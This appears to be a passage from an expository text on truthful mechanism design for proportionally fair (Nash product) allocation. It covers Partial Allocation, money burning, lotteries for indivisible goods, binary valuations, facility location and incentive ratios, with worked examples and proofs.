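In the example with two divisible goods, agent 2 values the goods at $(6, 4)$ and gets a value of 5 if both agents are honest. Reporting $(7.5, 2.5)$ raised this to 6. More generally, if she reports $(a, 10-a)$ for some $a$ between 5 and 8, maximising the product gives agent 1 a share $5/a$ of the first good. Agent 2's true value for the rest is

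$$6\Big(1 - \frac{5}{a}\Big) + 4 = 10 - \frac{30}{a}.$$

A report of $(7.9, 2.1)$ therefore gives her a value of about 6.2. She can get as close to 6.25 as she likes by moving her report towards agent 1's valuation, $(8, 2)$. But if she goes past it, she gets five eighths of the first good and none of the second, which is worth only 3.75 to her. Reporting something this close to agent 1's valuation is risky unless she knows that valuation well.

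### The Partial Allocation mechanism

A mechanism without money can still make lies costly by taking away goods. The computer scientists Jason Hartline and Tim Roughgarden called this "money burning". Cole and colleagues used it to design the *Partial Allocation mechanism* for divisible goods, which works as follows:

1. Find the proportionally fair allocation $x^*$, which has the largest product of reported valuations.
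2. For each agent $i$, find the allocation $x^{-i}$ that would have the largest product for the others if she were absent.
3. Give her only a fraction $f_i$ of each good in her bundle from step 1, where
$$f_i = \frac{\prod_{j \ne i} v_j(x^*)}{\prod_{j \ne i} v_j(x^{-i})},$$
and discard the rest.

The fraction $f_i$ is also the share of her value that she would keep under the percentage fee. It is at most 1, because the others could do at least as well without her by keeping the bundles they have in $x^*$.

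If a fraction $f_i$ of her bundle is worth a fraction $f_i$ of its value to her, she gets the same value as she would keep under the fee, so the same proof shows that this mechanism is truthful. Unlike with a percentage fee, nobody has to find out how much she values her bundle, because cutting the bundle by a third cuts her value by a third, whatever that value is.

In the two-good example, agent 1 keeps half of her bundle and agent 2 keeps two thirds of hers, so each ends up with a value of 3.33, as they did after the percentage fees. If agent 2 reports $(7.9, 2.1)$ instead, her bundle before the cut is worth 6.2 to her, but she keeps only 51% of it, which leaves her with a value of 3.14.

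### When half a bundle isn't worth half as much

The argument for truthfulness applies only to valuations that are *homogeneous* of degree one, meaning that multiplying a bundle by any fraction multiplies its value by the same fraction. Additive valuations have this property, and so do valuations of goods that are needed in fixed proportions, as when a computing job needs two processors for every unit of memory.

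Without this property, the cut may be too weak to deter lies. A team that can use only ten servers loses nothing if it gets twenty and gives up half. If an agent's value is proportional to the square root of the quantity she receives, halving her bundle reduces its value by only 29%. Cole and colleagues show how to correct for this if the shape of the value curve is known. For example, the mechanism should take away three quarters of this agent's bundle to halve its value.

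The parts of each good must also be alike. In *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*, Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023) study goods whose parts differ, such as land. Suppose agent 1 wants only the right half of a field, while agent 2 values the whole field at 1, spread evenly across it, and a meadow at 1. If both report honestly, agent 1 gets the right half of the field before the cut. This leaves agent 2 with 1.5 out of a possible 2, so agent 1 keeps three quarters of the right half.

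Suppose agent 1 claims to value the whole field evenly. Before any land is discarded, she gets the whole field. This leaves agent 2 with 1 out of 2, so agent 1 keeps half. If the mechanism always discards land from the left, she keeps the half she wants. Bei and colleagues prevent this by choosing the discarded part at random. Each piece of the field then has a 50% chance of being discarded, so the lie gets her only half of her value on average.

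### How much does each agent keep?

The inequality for proportional fairness also limits how much the mechanism can discard. Compare $x^*$ with the allocation $x^{-i}$, in which agent $i$ gets nothing. Her ratio of values is zero, so the other agents' ratios satisfy

$$\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{v_j(x^{-i})}{v_j(x^*)} \le n.$$

The average of these $n-1$ ratios is at most $\frac{n}{n-1}$. Their geometric mean cannot be larger than their average, so their product is at most $\big(\frac{n}{n-1}\big)^{n-1}$. Since $f_i$ is one divided by this product,

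$$f_i \ge \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)^{n-1}.$$

The right side is $\frac{1}{2}$ for two agents and $\frac{4}{9}$ for three, and it falls towards $1/e \approx 0.368$ as the number of agents grows. Each agent therefore gets more than 36% of her proportionally fair value.

No larger bound holds for this mechanism. With a single good, the proportionally fair allocation gives each agent $1/n$ of it. Without agent $i$, each of the others would get $\frac{1}{n-1}$, so $f_i$ equals the bound. With many agents, the mechanism discards almost 63% of the good to deter lies, although no lie could have helped any agent, since maximising the product divides a single good equally whatever the agents report.

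With unequal weights, the agent with the smallest weight can lose the largest fraction. If two agents with weights 3 and 1 share one good, they get three quarters and one quarter of it before the cut, and they keep 63% and 42% of these shares. Even with unequal weights, every agent keeps at least a fraction $1/e$ of its share.

### Could another truthful mechanism guarantee more?

Cole and colleagues prove that no truthful mechanism without payments can guarantee every agent more than a fraction

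$$\frac{n+1}{2n}$$

of her proportionally fair value, even if valuations are additive. This is 75% for two agents and falls towards 50%.

To see why, suppose that a truthful mechanism guarantees two agents a fraction $\rho$, and that there are 202 goods. Agent 1 values every good at 1, while agent 2 values one good at 201 and the others at 1. The proportionally fair allocation gives agent 2 her favourite good and agent 1 the other 201. The mechanism must therefore give agent 1 a value of at least $201\rho$, so she gets a share of about $\rho$ or more of some good that isn't agent 2's favourite.

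Now suppose that agent 1 values this good at 201. She could claim to value everything at 1 and get the same bundle as before, which would be worth about $401\rho$ to her. Reporting truthfully must give her at least as much. The same holds for agent 2, so for a suitable choice of the two favourites, the agents' values must add up to at least about $802\rho$. But the sum cannot exceed 602, which is 201 for each favourite and 1 for each of the other 200 goods. So $\rho$ can be at most about 0.75, and this bound approaches 0.75 as the number of goods grows.

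About a decade after this result, Bei and colleagues still gave $1/e$ as the guarantee and $\frac{1}{2}$ as the limit for large numbers of agents. Both figures concern the agent who does worst relative to her proportionally fair value. Cole and colleagues pointed out that the limit does not apply to the geometric mean, because a mechanism might get close to the largest geometric mean while one agent does very badly. They left open how close to that maximum a truthful mechanism could get.

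### The equal split

Giving each agent half of each good is also truthful, and in the two-good example it gives each agent a value of 5 instead of 3.33. Yet the two mechanisms have the same guarantee for two agents. An equal split gives each agent half of her value for all the goods, which is at least half of her proportionally fair value, because that value cannot exceed her value for all the goods.

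| Number of agents | Guarantee of the equal split | Guarantee of Partial Allocation | Limit for truthful mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 39% | 55% |
| Very many | almost 0 | 37% | 50% |

A worst-case guarantee limits how badly a mechanism can do, but it doesn't show which mechanism suits a particular group. For two agents, we can compare Partial Allocation with the equal split directly. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the agents' values for their proportionally fair bundles, as fractions of their values for all the goods. Under Partial Allocation, agent 1 keeps a fraction $u_2$ of her bundle and agent 2 keeps a fraction $u_1$ of hers. Each agent therefore gets a fraction $u_1u_2$ of her value for all the goods, compared with $\frac{1}{2}$ under the equal split.

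In the two-good example, $u_1u_2$ is $\frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{3}$. If the agents instead valued the goods at $(9, 1)$ and $(1, 9)$, Partial Allocation would give each agent 90% of her favourite good, for a value of 8.1, while the equal split would give each a value of 5. Partial Allocation is better than the equal split when people want sufficiently different things, because each person's presence then reduces the others' value less.

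The two agents always agree on which of the two mechanisms is better for them, so we can use that one. The combination is still truthful, because a lie would get an agent either half of her total value, as under the equal split, or no more than an honest report would get her under Partial Allocation. *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (2019) describes a mechanism of this kind by Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel that achieves at least two thirds of the largest sum of valuations, once the agents' values are scaled to have the same total.

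The combination doesn't improve the guarantee relative to proportional fairness, though. Suppose agent 1 wants only good A, and agent 2 values goods A and B equally. The proportionally fair allocation gives A to agent 1 and B to agent 2, but both mechanisms leave agent 1 with only half of A.

### Does discarding goods cause envy?

Like the mechanism with percentage fees, Partial Allocation is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism applied to the logarithms of the agents' valuations, with the discarded share as the payment. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms do not prevent envy in general, and envy is a concern here because the agents may have to give up different fractions of their bundles.

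With two agents and additive valuations, envy is still impossible. Agent 1 ends up with $u_1u_2$ of her total value. Before the cut, she values agent 2's bundle at $1 - u_1$ of her total. Agent 2 keeps a fraction $u_1$ of it, so she then values it at $u_1(1-u_1)$. She would envy agent 2 only if $1 - u_1$ exceeded $u_2$. But a proportionally fair allocation gives each of two agents at least half of her total value, so $1 - u_1 \le \frac{1}{2} \le u_2$. Cole and colleagues prove that the mechanism is also envy-free for any number of equally weighted agents if their valuations are additive or if they want goods in fixed proportions.

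### Many people and few goods

Cole and colleagues also designed the *Strong Demand Matching mechanism*, which does much better when many people want each good. It gives each agent a share of only one good. As in the market with equal incomes, each agent has one unit of toy money and wants the good that offers her the most value for money. All prices start at 1. A good can go to as many agents as its price rounded down, so a good with a price of 3.7 can go to three. If the agents can't all be served, the prices of the goods in excess demand rise by a common factor until they can. An agent whose good has a price of $p$ then gets a share $1/p$ of it.

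For example, suppose five agents share two goods that they all value equally. Both prices rise to 3, so the two goods can serve six agents. Each agent gets a third of one good, and a third of one good is left over. The proportionally fair allocation would give each agent two fifths of a good's value, so each gets 83% of their proportionally fair value.

In general, the mechanism guarantees each agent at least

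$$\min_j \frac{p_j^*}{\lceil p_j^* \rceil}$$

of her proportionally fair value, where $p_j^*$ is the price of good $j$ in the equilibrium from equal incomes and $\lceil p_j^* \rceil$ is that price rounded up. If every equilibrium price is at least 100, this is more than 99%. The prices add up to the number of agents, so they tend to be high when there are far more people than goods, as in the Czechoslovak voucher sale.

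The mechanism is truthful because its final prices are the lowest at which everyone can get a best buy. Suppose an agent's lie gets her a good that really is her best buy at the resulting prices. Then the same prices and assignment would also have given everyone a best buy if she had been honest. The prices after an honest report are therefore no higher, and she does at least as well. A longer argument covers lies that get her some other good.

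This mechanism also does better than its guarantee in the two-good example. At prices of 1, both agents want the first good. Its price rises to 1.5, where both goods give agent 2 the same value per unit of price. Agent 1 then gets two thirds of the first good and agent 2 gets all of the second, for values of $(5.33, 4)$. Each agent receives 80% of its proportionally fair value, compared with the 60% guaranteed by the equilibrium prices of 1.2 and 0.8.

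### Lotteries for houses

If a good is indivisible, a mechanism can treat a share of it as a probability of getting the whole. Partial Allocation then discards part of each agent's chance. *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching* (Abebe, Cole and colleagues, 2019) considers $n$ people who each need one of $n$ houses. Discarding chances would be unacceptable there, because somebody might end up homeless while a house stands empty.

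The solution measures each person's gain over a randomly chosen house, so a penalty can shrink the gain without taking away their house. The mechanism cannot offer everyone both a random house and an improvement on it, so it picks half of the people at random and runs Partial Allocation on their gains, with all the houses available. It then repeats this for the remaining people with what is left. The mechanism is truthful and always gives everyone a house.

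The guarantee is much weaker than $1/e$. Compared with the outcome that maximises the product of gains, somebody's gain may shrink by a factor that grows with $n$, although more slowly than any fixed power of $n$. But Abebe and colleagues show that if a mechanism uses only people's rankings of the houses, this factor can grow in proportion to $n$, even when the mechanism doesn't have to be truthful.

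### Dividing indivisible goods

When each person can receive several indivisible goods, deterministic truthful mechanisms do very badly. *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* (2026) restates the known result that the only ones that are also Pareto optimal are serial dictatorships, in which the first agent takes whatever she wants, the second chooses from the rest, and so on. Dropping Pareto optimality doesn't help much. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026) states that no deterministic truthful mechanism that hands out $m$ goods can guarantee two agents more than $1/\lfloor m/2 \rfloor$ of their maximin shares, which is a tenth when there are twenty goods.

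Recent work therefore uses lotteries that are *truthful in expectation*, meaning that no lie can raise an agent's average value. If valuations are additive, this average depends only on her probability of getting each good. Two lotteries with the same probabilities give her the same incentives, even if one can produce very unfair outcomes and the other cannot. So a designer can start with probabilities that make honesty optimal, then look for a lottery with those probabilities in which every possible outcome is fair.

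In *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods*, Bu and Tao (2024) achieve EF1 in this way for two agents, each of whom gets each good with probability $\frac{1}{2}$. One way to do this is to pair each agent's favourite good with her second favourite, her third with her fourth, and so on. We can always divide the goods into two bundles so that the two goods in each pair, for both agents, are in different bundles. A coin toss then decides which agent gets which bundle.

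The result is EF1. If an agent ignores the good in the other agent's bundle that came from her own top pair, each remaining good there is worth no more to her than the good she received from the pair above it. No agent can raise her expected value by lying, because she gets each good with probability 1/2 whatever she reports.

Equal probabilities are not enough to guarantee EF1 for three agents. Bu and Tao use different probabilities to achieve a weaker property, in which any envy would end if we removed one good from the envied bundle and added one to the envious agent's. They also show that no mechanism for two agents, randomised or not, can combine truthfulness and Pareto optimality with even much weaker limits on envy if each good can have one of three values.

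Maximin shares allow stronger guarantees for larger groups. Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag (2026), in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation*, start from a procedure in which the agents pick one good each in a fixed order and the last agent also gets everything left over. This is truthful but very unfair. They average the probabilities over $n$ orders, in which each agent comes last once, and then replace the unfair outcomes with fairer ones that have the same probabilities. Every outcome gives each agent at least

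$$\frac{1}{H_{n-1} + 2}$$

of her maximin share, where $H_k = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{k}$. That is about 21% for ten agents. Their mechanism uses only the agents' rankings, and no rule with this limitation can guarantee more than $1/H_n$, even if people always tell the truth. For two agents, a mechanism that uses some information about values as well guarantees two thirds.

The guarantee based on rankings falls towards zero as the number of agents grows. Ma, Tao and Wang found the first mechanism that is truthful in expectation and guarantees a fixed fraction of the maximin share for any number of agents. The fraction is one sixth, which is the larger of the two guarantees once there are at least 32 agents. Each agent nominates her $n-1$ favourite goods. Her probability of getting a good starts at $\frac{1}{n}$, rises by $\frac{1}{n}$ if she nominates it, and falls by $\frac{1}{n(n-1)}$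 for every other agent who does. If $T_i$ is the set of goods she nominates, her average value is

$$\frac{v_i(\text{everything})}{n} + \frac{v_i(T_i)}{n} - \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j \ne i} v_i(T_j).$$

Her report affects only the middle term, which is largest when she nominates her true favourites. The mechanism also uses her reported values to choose a lottery with these probabilities. It first assigns goods that their recipients value highly, then compensates agents who didn't get one with goods they value less.

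These mechanisms guarantee each agent part of her maximin share, but they can fall far short of the largest product. Suppose ten agents each want a different good and nothing else. Maximising the product would give each agent the good she wants, and so would Partial Allocation with probabilities, because the agents don't compete for the same goods. But each agent's maximin share is zero, because she cannot divide one valuable good between ten bundles, so one sixth of that share is also zero. Under the nomination rule, her chance of getting the only good she wants is at most 20%.

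## For which restricted valuations is exact truthful maximisation possible?

The mechanisms without money fall short of the largest product partly because they must work for a wide range of valuations. Fixed payments fail for a similar reason. An agent's values for two outcomes might change from $(4, 1)$ to $(14.5, 11)$, which raises their difference but lowers their ratio. If no agent can have two such valuations, a rule that maximises the product exactly may be truthful with fixed payments, or even without any.

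### Only the scale is private

Suppose two farms must agree on an irrigation schedule. Everybody knows how much each farm would harvest under each schedule, but only each farmer knows her own profit per tonne. Her valuation is then a public list of harvests multiplied by that private number $\lambda$.

Scaling an agent's valuation does not change which outcome maximises the product, so her report of $\lambda$ has no effect and she cannot gain by lying. Maximising the sum would still require payments here, to stop her from exaggerating her profit per tonne.

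### Agents who win or lose

Suppose two local radio stations could share a frequency, or a national station could use it alone. Each station earns 1 without the frequency, and this figure is public. With it, the local stations would earn 3 each and the national station would earn 8, but these figures are private.

| Winners | Values | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations 1 and 2 | (3, 3, 1) | 7 | 9 |
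| Station 3 | (1, 1, 8) | 10 | 8 |

The product is larger if the local stations win, while the sum is larger if the national station wins.

If a station's winning value rises, the product rises for every outcome in which it wins and stays the same for the others. A higher value therefore never turns a win into a loss. When each agent has one private number, this is enough for fixed payments to make the rule truthful. Station 1 wins if its value is above $8/3$, because $\frac{8}{3} \cdot 3 = 8$. It would earn 1 if it lost, so it pays $\frac{8}{3} - 1 = \frac{5}{3}$ and is left with $\frac{4}{3}$. Station 2 pays the same. Station 3 could win by reporting more than 9, but it would pay $9 - 1 = 8$ and be left with nothing.

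Differences and ratios do not conflict here, because only one of each station's two values is private. For the same reason, fixed payments and percentage fees can make the same rules truthful, as Dobzinski and colleagues prove. Under the percentage fee for the product, station 1 would pay five eighths of its value, or 1.875.

The losing values must be positive. If they were zero, both products in the table would be zero, and the rule could not rank the outcomes.

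This rule is truthful with fixed payments, but it is not an affine maximiser. If station 3's value is 8, the local stations win when $h_1h_2 > 8$, so the boundary between the two outcomes is a curve, whereas an affine maximiser would have a straight boundary. The local stations win at $(3, 3)$ but lose at $(5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, 5)$. An affine maximiser that rejected them at both of those last points would also have to reject them at the average, $(3.25, 3.25)$, and therefore at $(3, 3)$, where both values are lower. Only a rule that ignored both local stations could avoid this. Roberts' theorem does not apply, however many groups of stations could win, because a station cannot assign a separate value to each outcome.

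### Goods that people either want or don't want

Dividing several indivisible goods is harder, because an agent has a separate value for each one. Halpern, Psomas and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, study agents who value each good at either 0 or 1, so an agent's value is the number of goods she gets that she wants. Their rule works as follows:

1. Leave every good that nobody wants unallocated.
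2. Find the allocations with the largest product, using the usual repair when some agents must get zero.
3. Among these, choose one that is best for agent 1, break remaining ties in favour of agent 2, and so on.

This rule needs no payments. It is EF1, Pareto optimal and *group-strategyproof*, meaning that no group can make all its members better off by misreporting. The earlier result that leaves only serial dictatorships does not apply, because it requires at least three possible values for a good.

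*Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (Brandl, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) gives an example in which agent 1 wants goods 1 to 4, agent 2 wants goods 1, 2, 3 and 5, and nobody wants good 6. Agent 1 gets good 4 and two of the shared goods (1 to 3), while agent 2 gets good 5 and one shared good. If agent 2 hid her interest in good 5 to look worse off, she would get two shared goods, but nobody would get good 5, so her value would still be 2. If she claimed to want good 6, she would get that useless good too, but still only one shared good.

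If agent 2 still received good 5 after the first lie, the lie would raise her value to 3, so the rule leaves that good unallocated. Halpern and colleagues show that no version of the rule that allocates every good keeps all its guarantees.

To see why lying fails in general, consider a chain of transfers in which each agent passes on a good that the next one wants. The first agent loses a good, the last one gains a good, and everyone in between breaks even. If the first agent had $x$ goods and the last one had $y$, their part of the product changes from $xy$ to

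$$(x-1)(y+1) = xy + (x - y - 1),$$

which is larger exactly when $x > y + 1$. So when the product is at its maximum, no chain can lead from one agent to another who has at least two fewer goods.

Suppose agent $i$ could gain a good by lying. Halpern and colleagues prove that some other agent $j$ would lose one, that $j$ had at most one more good than $i$ under honest reports, and that after the lie a chain could return a good from $i$ to $j$. After the lie, $i$ therefore has at least one more good than $j$. If the gap is two or more, the chain would raise the product, so the rule would not have chosen this allocation. If the gap is exactly one, $j$ must have had one more good than $i$ under honest reports, which the rule permits only if $j$ comes before $i$ in the tie-breaking order. The chain would then leave the product unchanged and favour $j$, so the rule would have chosen the resulting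 allocation.

Other ways of breaking ties can give agents a reason to lie. In *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations*, Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2020) consider three agents who all want the same two goods. If ties favoured agents who want only one good, and then those with lower numbers, agent 3 could get a good by pretending to want only one.

Under this rule, an agent can still lie to help another agent without making herself worse off. Suppose agent 1 wants goods A and B, agent 2 wants only A, and agent 3 wants only B. If they are honest, agent 1 gets B, agent 2 gets A and agent 3 gets nothing. If agent 1 claims to want only A, she gets A, which is just as good for her, but agent 3 now gets B and agent 2 gets nothing.

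A lottery can offset the advantage that tie-breaking gives to agent 1. Halpern and colleagues first maximise the product as if the goods were divisible, then treat each share as a probability. They show that some lottery with these probabilities uses only indivisible allocations that maximise the product. In the example with six goods, each agent would get 2.5 goods in expectation, and agent 1 would end up with either 3 or 2. The lottery is envy-free in expectation, and no group can raise every member's expected value by lying.

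### Is the product special here?

When all values are 0 or 1, other measures lead to the same allocations as the product. For any strictly concave function $f$, moving a good from an agent with $x$ goods to one with $y$ raises the sum of $f$ exactly when $x > y + 1$. The same condition applies to the product and to the *leximin* rule, which maximises the lowest value, then the second lowest, and so on. Brandl and colleagues therefore warn against reading their results as an argument for the product over leximin.

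Brandl and colleagues prove that a rule must always maximise the product if it is EF1, truthful, allocates exactly the goods that somebody wants, and meets two consistency conditions. Relabelling the goods must not change anyone's value, and the allocation must stay the same when an agent stops wanting a good that she wasn't getting. Fairness and Pareto optimality alone do not force a rule to maximise the product. If agent 1 wants goods 1 to 4 and agent 2 wants goods 3 to 8, the product is largest when each gets four goods, but giving agent 1 only goods 1 and 2 and agent 2 the other six is also envy-free and Pareto optimal.

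### Goods that can replace each other

Babaioff and colleagues extend the rule to agents for whom a wanted good may become worthless once they have others. In their example, art students want as many shifts as possible as museum guides, but a student who can work only two shifts a week gains nothing from a third that week. They call a valuation *dichotomous* if each extra good adds either 0 or 1 to it. A dichotomous valuation is *matroid-rank* if it is also submodular, meaning that having more goods never increases what another one adds.

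For these valuations, there is always an allocation that, for every k, gives its k worst-off agents at least as much total value as any other allocation gives its own k worst-off agents. Such an allocation maximises the product, the sum and the minimum of the agents' values. The mechanism chooses one, breaks ties by a fixed order of agents, and never gives an agent a good that adds nothing to her value.

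The proof of truthfulness compares a lie with a report of part of the truth. Suppose a student lies and receives a set of shifts, and let $B$ be a smallest subset with the same true value to her. Babaioff and colleagues show that she would have received exactly $B$ if she had reported interest only in $B$. That report is part of the truth, since each shift in $B$ adds 1 to her value. They also show that adding the rest of her true interests to the report never lowers the value she receives, so telling the full truth is at least as good for her as lying.

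*Truthful and Fair Mechanisms for Matroid-Rank Valuations* (2021) strengthens this result to group-strategyproofness, and *Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations* (2023) extends it to the weighted Nash product. However, an agent with a matroid-rank valuation may get only half of her maximin share, while every agent gets her full share when values are additive and each is 0 or 1.

### Slightly unequal goods

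These results depend on every wanted good being worth exactly the same to an agent. Suppose two agents both value one good at 1 and another at 1.01. The product is largest when each gets one good, so at least one agent has some chance of getting the worse good. If she claims that it is worthless to her, the rule must give her the better one to maximise the product. Babaioff and colleagues show that lotteries cannot remove this incentive to lie, even if the mechanism ignores the small differences and maximises the product of the numbers of wanted goods the agents receive.

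She gains at most 1% by lying, so this failure is mild. If the differences are small enough, Babaioff and colleagues can also restore truthfulness on average by setting aside one or two randomly chosen goods and allocating them by a separate order of priority. An agent who makes any harmful misreport then risks losing a whole good, which outweighs the small gain. But this mechanism no longer always maximises the product.

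### When an agent must choose between sets

Truthfulness also fails for some dichotomous valuations that are not submodular. Suppose two organisers want concert tickets for as many friends as possible, but each group can travel to only one city. An organiser who would consider both Berlin and Paris values a bundle at the larger of its number of Berlin tickets and its number of Paris tickets. This valuation is *XOS*, meaning that it is the maximum of several additive valuations. It is also dichotomous, because each extra ticket adds 0 or 1. But it is not submodular. If she has only two Berlin tickets, a Paris ticket adds nothing, but if she also has two Paris tickets, a third Paris ticket adds 1.

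Let there be three Berlin tickets and one Paris ticket. If both organisers consider only Berlin, the product is largest when one of them gets two tickets and the other gets one. Call the one with two tickets organiser 1. Now suppose she would also consider Paris. The product is then largest, at $1 \cdot 3$, when she gets the Paris ticket and the other organiser gets all three Berlin tickets. She does better by hiding her interest in Paris, because she then gets two Berlin tickets.

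Babaioff and colleagues use a larger version to bound what any deterministic truthful mechanism without money can achieve. Suppose such a mechanism always reaches a fraction $c$ of the largest geometric mean, and there are $N$ Berlin tickets. If both organisers consider only Berlin, the largest geometric mean is $N/2$, so the mechanism must hand out at least $cN$ Berlin tickets, and one organiser, say organiser 1, gets at least $cN/2$.

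Let the number of Paris tickets be just below $cN/2$. If organiser 1 would go to either city, a truthful mechanism cannot send her to Paris, because she would get more by claiming to consider only Berlin. Both groups must then share the Berlin tickets, so the geometric mean is at most $N/2$. Sending her to Paris and the other group to Berlin would achieve nearly $\sqrt{N \cdot cN/2}$. The mechanism can keep its guarantee only if

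$$\frac{N}{2} \ge c \cdot N\sqrt{\frac{c}{2}}, \qquad \text{which means that} \qquad c \le 2^{-1/3} \approx 0.79.$$

For the product itself, the limit is about 63%. But with percentage fees, maximising the product exactly is truthful for these valuations too.

### Where to build the pool

In Moulin's swimming pool example, each resident's private information is a single number, her location $x$ between 0 and 1. Let her value for a pool at $y$ be $1 - |x - y|$. As we saw, maximising the product puts the pool at $\frac{1}{4}$ if the residents live at 0 and $\frac{1}{2}$. The second resident could claim to live at 1, which would move the pool to her actual location. The rule is therefore not truthful without payments.

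If residents can pay, a simple fixed payment solves the problem. Let $y_0$ be the location that maximises the product for everybody else, and charge her $|y - y_0|$, the distance by which she moves the pool. She is left with

$$1 - |x - y| - |y - y_0| \;\le\; 1 - |x - y_0|,$$

because going from $x$ to $y_0$ by way of $y$ cannot be shorter than going directly. An honest report achieves this upper limit, since the product is then largest somewhere between $x$ and $y_0$. Outside that interval, moving the pool back towards it would raise both her value and the others' product. The incentive is weak, though. She does equally well with any report that puts the pool between $x$ and $y_0$, so she has no reason to lie but often no strict reason to be honest either.

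*Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (Walsh, 2025) studies mechanisms without payments. Building the pool at the median resident's location is truthful, but it can approximate the maximum product of valuations arbitrarily badly. With residents at 0 and 1, one of them gets a value of zero, so the product is zero, while a pool in the middle would give both $\frac{1}{2}$.

A better rule puts the pool at $\frac{1}{2}$ if there are residents on both sides, and otherwise at the resident closest to $\frac{1}{2}$. If everyone lives to the left of $\frac{1}{2}$, for example, the rightmost resident gets the pool at her own location, and the others could only move it further from themselves by misreporting. Everybody gets a value of at least $\frac{1}{2}$ and nobody can get more than 1, so the geometric mean is at least half of its maximum.

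No deterministic truthful rule that is Pareto optimal and treats residents alike can guarantee more than about 94% of the maximum geometric mean. With two residents, a theorem of Moulin's implies that such a rule must choose the median of their two locations and some fixed point. If the fixed point is $\frac{1}{2}$ and the residents live at $\frac{1}{2}$ and 1, the rule puts the pool at $\frac{1}{2}$, which gives a geometric mean of 0.71, while putting it at $\frac{3}{4}$ would give 0.75. For any other fixed point, some pair of locations gives a lower percentage.

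These guarantees are much weaker when stated for the product itself. Suppose nine residents live at 0 and one lives at $\frac{1}{2}$. Walsh's rule puts the pool at $\frac{1}{2}$, where the geometric mean is 0.54, compared with 0.93 at 0, but the product is 256 times smaller than at 0. *Nash Welfare and Facility Location* (2023) shows that no truthful mechanism can guarantee a fixed fraction of the largest product across all numbers of residents.

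Lotteries do not necessarily help. One truthful lottery builds the pool at the leftmost resident with probability $\frac{1}{4}$, at the rightmost with probability $\frac{1}{4}$, and halfway between them otherwise. Among truthful mechanisms, it gives the best possible guarantee for the longest expected distance anyone must travel. But if one resident lives at 1 and a large number live at 0, its expected geometric mean is only about a quarter of the maximum, because half of the time somebody gets a value of zero.

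## What can people gain by lying to a rule that maximises the product?

Outside special cases like these, people can sometimes gain by lying to a rule that maximises the product without payments. The rule may still be worth using if liars gain little, if they would struggle to find a lie that helps them, or if the outcome stays good when everybody lies.

### Two out of three

In 2021, Florian Brandl and colleagues proved that no truthful rule for dividing a shared budget is both Pareto optimal and certain to give every voter a positive valuation. The second condition is weak, since a voter's valuation is positive if any money goes to a project she approves. In *Distribution Rules under Dichotomous Preferences*, Brandt states the theorem for at least four projects and six voters.

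A rule can have any two of the three properties. Maximising the sum is truthful and Pareto optimal, but people whose projects are unpopular can get nothing. Under the *conditional utilitarian rule*, each voter controls an equal part of the budget, and her part goes to whichever of her approved projects has the most supporters. This is truthful and gives everyone something, but the outcome may not be Pareto optimal.

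In the earlier example with voters $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,c\}$, $\{b,d\}$, $\{c,d\}$ and $\{d\}$, the rule spends 20% on $a$, 10% each on $b$ and $c$, and 60% on $d$ if a voter's money is split equally when her projects tie. This is not Pareto optimal, because spending 30% on $a$ and 70% on $d$ would raise the last voter's valuation from 60% to 70% and leave everyone else's unchanged. The Nash product rule is Pareto optimal and gives everyone something, so it cannot be truthful.

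### How much can one liar gain?

The *incentive ratio* of a rule is the largest factor by which an agent can multiply her own value by misreporting. A truthful rule has a ratio of 1. Aziz and colleagues prove that the Nash product rule has a ratio of 2.

In an example adapted from their paper, twenty voters divide a budget between a library and three parks. Nine want only the library, and eight would be happy with any of the parks. The other three each want the library and a different park, the one nearest home. If everyone is honest, the library gets 57% and each park gets about 14%, so each of these three has a valuation of 71%.

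Suppose one of them hides her interest in the library. The library's share falls only to 55%, and the other 45% goes to her own park, because the eight park lovers don't mind which park gets the money. All the money then goes to projects she likes, so her valuation rises to 100%, a gain of 40%. With more parks and many more voters, her valuation when she is honest falls towards 50%, while lying still gives her 100%, so the ratio between the two valuations comes as close to 2 as we like.

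To see why it can't be larger, let $u_j$ be voter $j$'s true value for the outcome if everyone is honest, and $w_j$ her true value for the outcome after voter $i$ lies. The honest outcome is proportionally fair, so

$$\sum_j \frac{w_j}{u_j} \le n.$$

If the others' ratios are not too small, the liar's ratio can't be too large. Recall that one agent's presence can lower the others' product to no less than $(1-\frac{1}{n})^{n-1}$ of the most they could have without her. This holds whatever she reports, so it holds after the lie. Before the lie, the others had at most that maximum. Therefore

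$$\prod_{j \ne i} \frac{w_j}{u_j} \ge \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^{n-1}.$$

The geometric mean of these $n-1$ ratios is at least $1-\frac{1}{n}$. Their average is at least as large, so they add up to at least $(n-1)^2/n$. That leaves the liar with

$$\frac{w_i}{u_i} \le n - \frac{(n-1)^2}{n} = 2 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

Aziz and colleagues use the simpler bound $1/e$ for the product of the others' ratios, which gives 2. They also show that the inequality for proportional fairness holds for all concave valuations, so the result covers voters for whom each extra euro on a project matters less than the last.

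### Divisible goods

The same argument works for divisible goods with additive valuations. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016), in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, give an example in which agent 1 wants only good A, while agent 2 values A and B equally. If both are honest, agent 2 gets only B, which is half of her total value. If she claims to want almost nothing but A, she gets nearly half of A as well as all of B. This raises her value to almost three quarters of the total, a gain of nearly 50%, where 50% is the most that the formula $2 - \frac{1}{n}$ allows for two agents.

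The ratio of 2 for goods is an older result, which Bei and colleagues credit to work by Ning Chen and others on markets with toy money. That work also covers unequal budgets. Bei and colleagues extend the result to goods whose parts differ, such as land.

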